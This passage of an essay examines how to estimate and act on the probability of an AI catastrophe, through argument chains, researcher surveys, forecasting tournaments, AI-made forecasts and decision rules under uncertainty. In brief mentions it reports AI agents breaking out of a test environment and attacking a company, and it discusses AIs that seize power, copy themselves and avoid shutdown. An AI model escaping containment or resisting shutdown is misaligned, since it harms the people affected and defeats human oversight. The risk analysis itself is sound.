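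This framing can mislead in the same way. A pessimist could list ten routes to disaster, give each a 10% chance, treat them as independent, and arrive at a 65% chance of at least one. If the routes share a cause, such as one careless company, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the true chance could be much closer to 10%. Carlsmith also wrote his argument as a list of ways to avoid disaster, and with matching probabilities it gave the same 5%. So the framing matters only because it affects which numbers people find natural, but that effect can be large when the guesses are this loose.

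### Bates and the typical result

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought analysts had neglected how uncertain each step is. His essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered in a 2022 contest run by the charitable Future Fund, applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations.

To illustrate the effect he had in mind, suppose disaster requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. This gives eight equally likely combinations.

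| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, but seven of the eight combinations are below it. One low step makes the product small, and a high step can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. The mean is this high only because of the one very dangerous combination.

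Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to ask about the risk once advanced AI exists, with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied together one randomly chosen answer to each question. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. He summarised the simulations with a single figure of 1.6%.

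Critics objected to how Bates calculated that figure. He took the geometric mean of the odds, which meant converting each risk into odds, multiplying them together, taking roughly the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Forecasters often combine different people's opinions this way, and there are respectable arguments for it. But if the simulations stand for different ways the world might be, the overall risk is their ordinary average, which came to 9.65%. On that reading, Bates's own results rule out the lower figure, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the average by itself.

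In one example bet, a machine is equally likely to be set to a 1% or a 49% chance of paying out. The player gets $80 for a win and pays $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the player gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would put the chance at about 9% and turn the bet down.

Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for both averages and that he cared more about the spread. He gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly chance of an electrical fire. If the owner learns that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one electrician and 1% for all others, 10% may still be the right figure for pricing insurance, but the sensible next step is to find out who wired the house. For AI, he thought it would be most useful to find out whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. This is a good reason to study the individual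 steps, whichever average is right.

The simulations have another weakness, which Bates acknowledged. They combine one person's answer on one step with someone else's answer on the next, although people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. For example, Carlsmith and nine of the people who reviewed his argument gave figures for all six premises. Multiplying each person's own six figures gives ten results that average 10.6%, but shuffling the answers between people, as Bates's method does, lowers the expected average to 5.6%.

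The spread of answers is also ambiguous. If a quarter of respondents think alignment is easy and the rest think it is nearly impossible, they may disagree about a fixed fact that no policy can change, or about whether careful or careless companies will build the systems, which governments can influence. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so a high chance of a "low-risk world" doesn't show that work on safety is worth less.

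### When the argument itself may be wrong

Varying the inputs tests a model only on the assumption that its structure is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and let A stand for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only part of the formula that a risk assessment supplies. In their example, an assessment puts a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in it, and that the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if there were. The calculation is:

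1. If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
2. If it is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
3. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

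The correction raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative figure is higher. Thorstad's estimate is one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000, some 500 times his figure. The correction also lowers an estimate close to 100%, since most alternatives are lower. Someone whose argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99%, but who sees a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 10% risk if it does, should estimate about 90%.

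Correcting Carlsmith's 5% for the chance that his argument is flawed could raise or lower it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound. If the risk given an unsound argument is 1%, because AI turns out to be an ordinary technology that people can control, the total falls to 3%. If that risk is instead 20%, because he missed several routes to disaster, the total rises to 12.5%. Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities. With a flaw rate of one in a thousand, it could move 5% by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, but an untested six-step argument about future technology is much more likely than that to be wrong.

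A second argument helps if it is independent of the first, but arguments about AI are rarely independent of each other. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, mostly changed the numbers in his argument and kept its structure.

As with Karnofsky's adjustment, correcting Carlsmith's estimate could count the same doubts twice, because he tried to build his general doubts about such arguments into his credences. Adjusting for any remaining doubt still requires a value for P(X|not A), the risk if his argument fails, which has to come from outside the argument.

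## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and forecasts made by AI

Carlsmith's estimate came from one person, and Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers. Other researchers have collected estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, usually without asking them to adopt any one argument.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in a leading journal or at one of five leading conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by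 mistake.

One question was about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% even if few change their minds. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If one or two in every hundred respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too.

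AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But in 2024 they gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart, though differences in the definitions may explain some of the gap. Someone planning alignment research in 2024 would have had 18 years according to the first date and 74 according to the second.

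Analysts' choices affect these dates too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give only pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of such machines by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, so an analyst who uses the mean will probably report an earlier date for a 50% chance than one who uses the median.

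### Who answered and what they knew

When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, a reader objected that only 15% of the people invited had replied. Researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. The response rate in 2024 was even lower. If researchers who would give a probability of at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 51% of respondents but only 34% of the people invited, so the median for everyone invited would be below 10%.

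In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that such a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about that subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group.

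This last result is good evidence that people with a special interest in AI risk did not drive the median. It also makes the median less convincing as expert opinion, because people who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the same figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts with strong technical skills had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A researcher can, for example, publish excellent work on image recognition without having considered whether people could control superhuman AI.

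Self-selection can have a much larger effect at a public event. Before a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the same question. Their median was about 50%, ten times the figure from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts, by contrast, probably samples too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

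Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. She thinks their main value is in refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which they do. The answers don't show that researchers agree on a remedy. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at the current pace.

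### The 2022 tournament

Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether discussion would bring participants' estimates closer together. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October.

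The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, worked in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

By the end, few people had changed their minds much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

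If each group had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, both should have moved towards the middle when they learned that they disagreed. The experts could argue that they understood AI better, and the superforecasters that they had better forecasting records. Neither argument is decisive, because nobody had a record of forecasting extinction.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of some short-range questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

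| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. They gave the actual Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But that calculation treats the questions as independent, and all four depended on how fast AI would improve. A single mistaken belief about that speed could have caused every miss, so the four questions together may provide little more evidence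 than one, favouring the experts by between two and four to one.

Across all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%.

### Disagreement about when harm would come

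A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists, half of them concerned about AI risk and half sceptical. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

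The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would bring humanity close to extinction or cause a severe fall in human wellbeing in that time. The concerned group's figure was about 1.3 times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for the period to 2100.

Timing probably explains much of this difference, but the two questions also covered different events. A world of miserable survivors would count in the 1,000-year question but might not count as an existential catastrophe in the question about 2100. People with almost no idea what will happen over ten centuries may also choose middling probabilities, as titotal's imaginary Ed did for the Yellowstone volcano.

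Both groups put the chance of very capable AI arriving before 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed mainly about how soon it would do lasting harm and whether people would have time to respond. If such AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, it will have 30 more years to cause a catastrophe before 2100. An earlier arrival should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate somewhat, but the size of the increase depends on whether the danger comes soon after AI arrives or builds up over centuries.

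### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now tracks how opinions change by asking for forecasts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This definition excludes a permanent loss of human power that kills few people, which AI Impacts' question includes.

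The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' unconditional medians, which assume neither scenario. The last row of the table shows forecasts the institute obtained from AI models in September.

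| Forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, unconditional | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, unconditional | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Quoting the experts' 10% without its condition gives twice their estimate for 2100. The experts' three rows are fairly consistent. Weighting the rapid world at 25% and the slow world at 75% produces about 0.3%, 2% and 4%. This is only a rough check, because progress could fall between rapid and slow, and medians don't have to combine in this way.

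The risk under rapid progress is five times the risk under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times for 2030. Some forecasters who expected fewer deaths thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

The experts on the panel estimated what share of the panel would later say that the world most closely matched the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this result as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different claim. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal apparently played an important part in getting the wording corrected.

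Experts and superforecasters were much less divided about smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters do not generally think AI is safe. The public's median was 35%.

If such an event happens, both groups thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. People can check these forecasts long before 2100, provided they agree on what counts as such an event.

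People may disagree about what counts as even a simple-sounding event. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

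### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, for which AI models repeat this kind of forecast every week. The first four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to *AIRO* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with short explanations. The institute then takes the median, giving every model equal weight.

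On 10 September, the models gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030. Their median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' 2%. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

Timing may explain some of the difference between the AI models' forecasts and the experts'. The experts answered before July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and the models answered afterwards. However, the institute asked the two groups similar but not identical questions, and four models are too few to reveal much about the typical opinion of AI systems. The models' forecasts are also not independent, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and a web search can turn up published risk estimates.

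The models' median forecast for the first 12 months was a risk of only 0.01%. If the risk stayed at that level, it would total about 0.04% by the end of 2030, less than a tenth of the median forecast for that date. The medians imply that the yearly risk rises to about 0.28% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to about 0.14% for the rest of the century. This pattern is consistent with a dangerous period around the middle of the century, but nobody can check it soon.

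The case for taking AI forecasts seriously rests on ForecastBench, the institute's test, which scores forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the test in July 2026. Automation also makes it easy to get forecasts for many dates and levels of harm. But AI models that match superforecasters may share their weaknesses, and superforecasters did poorly at forecasting AI progress.

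### Public claims of 10% or more

Some people who have worked closely on AI give much higher figures in public. Several did so in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future:

- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported.
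- The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
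- Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report.

Comparing only the percentages understates how far these claims are from the panel's median. Extinction would far exceed the panel's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, so it cannot be more likely than such a catastrophe over the same period. Yet Hubinger's figure for a single decade is more than twice the median expert's 5% for the less extreme disaster over seven decades.

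Paraphrase can widen the apparent gap. The institute's post on AIRO says that Dario Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But in 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

Other warnings have no number, so nobody can compare them with Hubinger's figure. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

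People inside AI companies are worth asking because they can see systems and failures that outsiders can't. But those who speak publicly are not a random sample. Nanda's and Irving's figures come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found participants through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

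When several people put the risk at 10%, their agreement confirms the figure less than matching readings from several instruments would, because 10% is a natural figure to choose for a risk one considers far too high to accept. Yudkowsky used it in much this way in the dispute over friendly AI. The publicly stated estimates are good evidence that some well-informed people are seriously worried, but weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

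### Eighteen months of underestimates

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
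| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

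Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also considers the *AI 2027* scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, although it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

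*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an earlier check, found that before 2025 began, OpenAI's o3 had already passed the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of that year.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd thinks the solution is probably correct, though full validation could take years.

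According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), LEAP's experts disagreed widely in 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The panel's median doesn't show this disagreement. If the solution holds up, the first group was much closer, but one result can't show that its members will be right about other subjects.

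Todd's list probably makes the general underestimate look somewhat larger than it was, because in October 2026 he could already count an end-of-year forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't yet confirm that one was too high. Many of the misses also share a cause. In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

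The size of the errors also varied by area. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by this point. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The record supports the claim that people underestimated AI's performance on difficult tests, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast AI changes the wider world.

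### Conditional and causal questions

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He bases this partly on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute. He thinks it is still unknown how far this skill extends to other kinds of questions, and his first three examples of such questions all matter for AI risk.

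The first kind is conditional, meaning it concerns how likely one event is if another happens. Governments need such forecasts to know what would follow from a policy. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The people Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still placed the models below top superforecasters. These weaknesses are a reason for caution about AIRO's own conditional forecasts. A model's estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was typically 1.42 times as high under the assumption that AI capabilities would reach the top quarter of that model's expected range by March 2027.

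Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. In Alexander's example, a bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A forecaster could correctly link a Democratic victory to a bad economy even though the victory did not cause it.

The same problem affects the panel's slow and rapid worlds. Suppose half of all possible futures have weak government oversight and half have strong oversight. Under weak oversight, AI progress is rapid 80% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 9%, whatever the speed. Under strong oversight, progress is rapid 20% of the time and the risk is 1%, again whatever the speed. The conditional forecasts are then:

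- With rapid progress: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4%
- With slow progress: 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.6%

The risk is almost three times as high with rapid progress, but slowing AI down without changing oversight would not reduce it. The panel's fivefold difference could likewise come partly from speed itself and partly from other things that tend to accompany it. Many panel members said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but the medians don't show how much of the difference comes from this.

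Forecasters can try to separate the causes by adding more variables, such as the level of oversight, and changing only one. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to consider but feasible for an AI. The institute is testing the idea with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Success there would be encouraging, but unlike AI development, *Freeciv* has known rules and researchers can replay it.

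Alexander's third example is AI progress. He says that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Some of the experts he spoke to doubted that forecasts of AI were unusually bad. Still, the repeated misses Todd describes were all in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the errors were random.

### How far short-range accuracy carries

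Someone who accepts Todd's evidence has a reason to move towards the forecasts that assume rapid progress. The panel's figures suggest that an expert with the median views who became certain of rapid progress should raise their estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. To reach Irving's 50%, the expert would also have to think AI much harder to control, and a record of predicting test scores provides little evidence about that.

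The people who forecast AI progress best therefore haven't earned the same trust on extinction. The leaders of AI companies were close to right about the speed of progress, partly because they knew what they were building and could decide how much to spend on it. Neither advantage lets them predict whether their safety methods will work on much more capable systems. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about world politics, but they made large errors when forecasting results on AI tests only three years ahead.

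Short-range records are still useful for finding and removing bad assumptions. A forecaster who keeps expecting AI to stall, and keeps being wrong, should stop using a stall to justify a low risk estimate. Todd was able to change his method because he learned of his early misses within months, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their estimates for 2100 closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that even an answer to that question would close only a small part of the gap.

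## Choosing what to do when the probability is a wide range

Governments and AI companies have to make decisions long before anyone can show which estimate of the probability of catastrophe is right. Sometimes the same choice is best at every probability a reasonable person might defend, so they don't need to know which estimate is right.

### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the analyst finds the probability at which two options are equally good, then checks whether all the credible estimates lie on one side of it.

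Suppose an AI accident would cost $20 billion and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution breaks even when its cost equals the average loss it prevents:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

If the precaution costs $50 million, the break-even probability is $50 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects a net gain of $50 million from the precaution, and someone who puts it at 20% expects $1.95 billion. Both should take the precaution, even though their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. A government in this position can justify its choice to the public without defending any single estimate.

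If the precaution is instead a long delay that costs $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to 10%, which is inside the range. The delay loses $900 million on average at 1% and gains $1 billion at 20%, so the two people now disagree about whether to delay. They could pay for research into which estimate is closer, or look for a cheaper precaution. One that halved the risk for less than $100 million would be worth buying at any probability in the range.

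The formula also requires an estimate of how well the precaution works. If the $50 million precaution removes only 2% of the risk instead of 50%, its break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 12.5%. That estimate is often as uncertain as the probability of the accident, and Karnofsky wanted donors to shrink this kind of figure towards a prior.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Extinction is much harder to value in dollars than a $20 billion accident. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what chance of extinction a "benevolent social planner" who makes decisions for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

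In their simplest case, AI takes over the world's important decisions. If it shares human goals, consumption grows by between 5% and 40% a year, depending on the scenario. If it doesn't, everyone dies at once. Without a takeover, nobody faces a risk of extinction from AI and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. Let *W* be the total value of the future without a takeover and *V* the value of the future with a well-behaved AI, and count extinction as zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*) × *V* = *W*, so the highest tolerable risk is:

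*p* = 1 − *W* ÷ *V*

Both values depend on how much the planner discounts the future and on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If relative risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches an upper limit. The table shows the tolerable risk when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

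| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 5% growth | AI brings 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. They conclude that the planner should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe. They also warn that an individual's choices may not reveal how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

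The 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption about how much people consume today. The model measures consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts wellbeing at 99.5% of its upper limit, so even unlimited growth could add almost nothing. If people today consume only 100 times what they need to survive, wellbeing is at 90% of its limit, and the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6%.

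These thresholds assume that AI takes over, whereas most published forecasts also include futures in which it doesn't. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction, all of it through a takeover, and a 25% chance of a takeover should divide the first by the second and compare the result, 20%, with the thresholds. That is far above 0.28% and 6% but well below 45%, so the decision depends on how much extra wealth is worth, and a better forecast might not change it.

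Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1 and growth of 30%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, consumption would return to its starting level in seven or eight years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. They infer that society spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation shows that removing the risk would be extremely valuable, but whether more spending would remove it depends on how hard alignment is, which the model leaves out.

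### Imprecise probability

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number. It can describe one person's beliefs as well as a disagreement between several people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one exact probability. When the members disagree about which option is best, the person whose beliefs they represent needs another rule for choosing.

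*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several decision rules using a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The table shows four of the paper's six options and omits two that are each worse than one of these four at every probability in the range.

| Option | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Average payoff if heads is 28% likely | Average payoff if heads is 70% likely |
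|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

- *Worst case*: choose the option whose lowest average payoff is highest. This selects D, since C could average as little as 2.28.
- *Any admissible probability*: choose any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. This allows B (best below 40%), C (best from 40% to 67%) and A (best above that), but never D.
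- *Refusing to rank*: reject an option only if one other option beats it at every probability in the range. This allows all four. B beats D when heads is less than about 41% likely and C beats D when heads is more than 35% likely, but neither does so throughout.

As Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, all three rules reject an option if another option beats it at every probability in the set. If the set contains only one probability, all three reduce to choosing the option with the highest expected value.

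For the $1 billion delay, the worst-case rule uses only the 20% estimate. At that estimate, the expected loss is $3 billion with the delay, including its cost, and $4 billion without it, so delay is the better choice under this rule. The other two rules allow either choice.

The main objection to imprecise probability is that, if the range is wide enough, the looser rules allow almost any policy. They can even seem to allow turning down a sure profit. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second has the same payoffs with heads and tails swapped. Someone who can't rank either bet against doing nothing may refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

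Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that some rules for choosing with them do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think a rule may reasonably permit the refusal, and that being unable to rank some options accurately describes a person with little evidence. That is a fair defence of imprecise probability as a description of belief, but a government that has to approve or block an AI system still needs a further reason to choose.

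Evidence can make the looser rules stricter over time. Suppose someone's range is 1% to 20%, and they learn something that is ten times as likely if the danger isn't real as if it is. Their range falls to between 0.1% and 2.4%, entirely below the delay's break-even point of 10%, so every rule rejects the delay. But someone who claims to know nothing about AI risk, and so starts with a range from 0% to 100%, will still have that range after any amount of such evidence.

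### When a precaution might make things worse

Everything so far assumes that the precaution lowers the risk, but we may be deeply unsure whether it lowers the risk or raises it. Philosophers call this kind of doubt, about whether an action does more good than harm overall, "cluelessness".

Suppose a research programme will either cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fifth or help companies build powerful AI sooner and so raise the risk by a fifth. Dana thinks the good result has a 60% chance, so she expects the risk to fall by 4% of its present level. Erik thinks the good result has a 40% chance, so he expects it to rise by the same amount. If both learn that the present risk is 10% instead of 1%, the effect they expect becomes ten times larger, but they still disagree about its direction. Wei Dai raised this kind of doubt about MIRI's mathematics.

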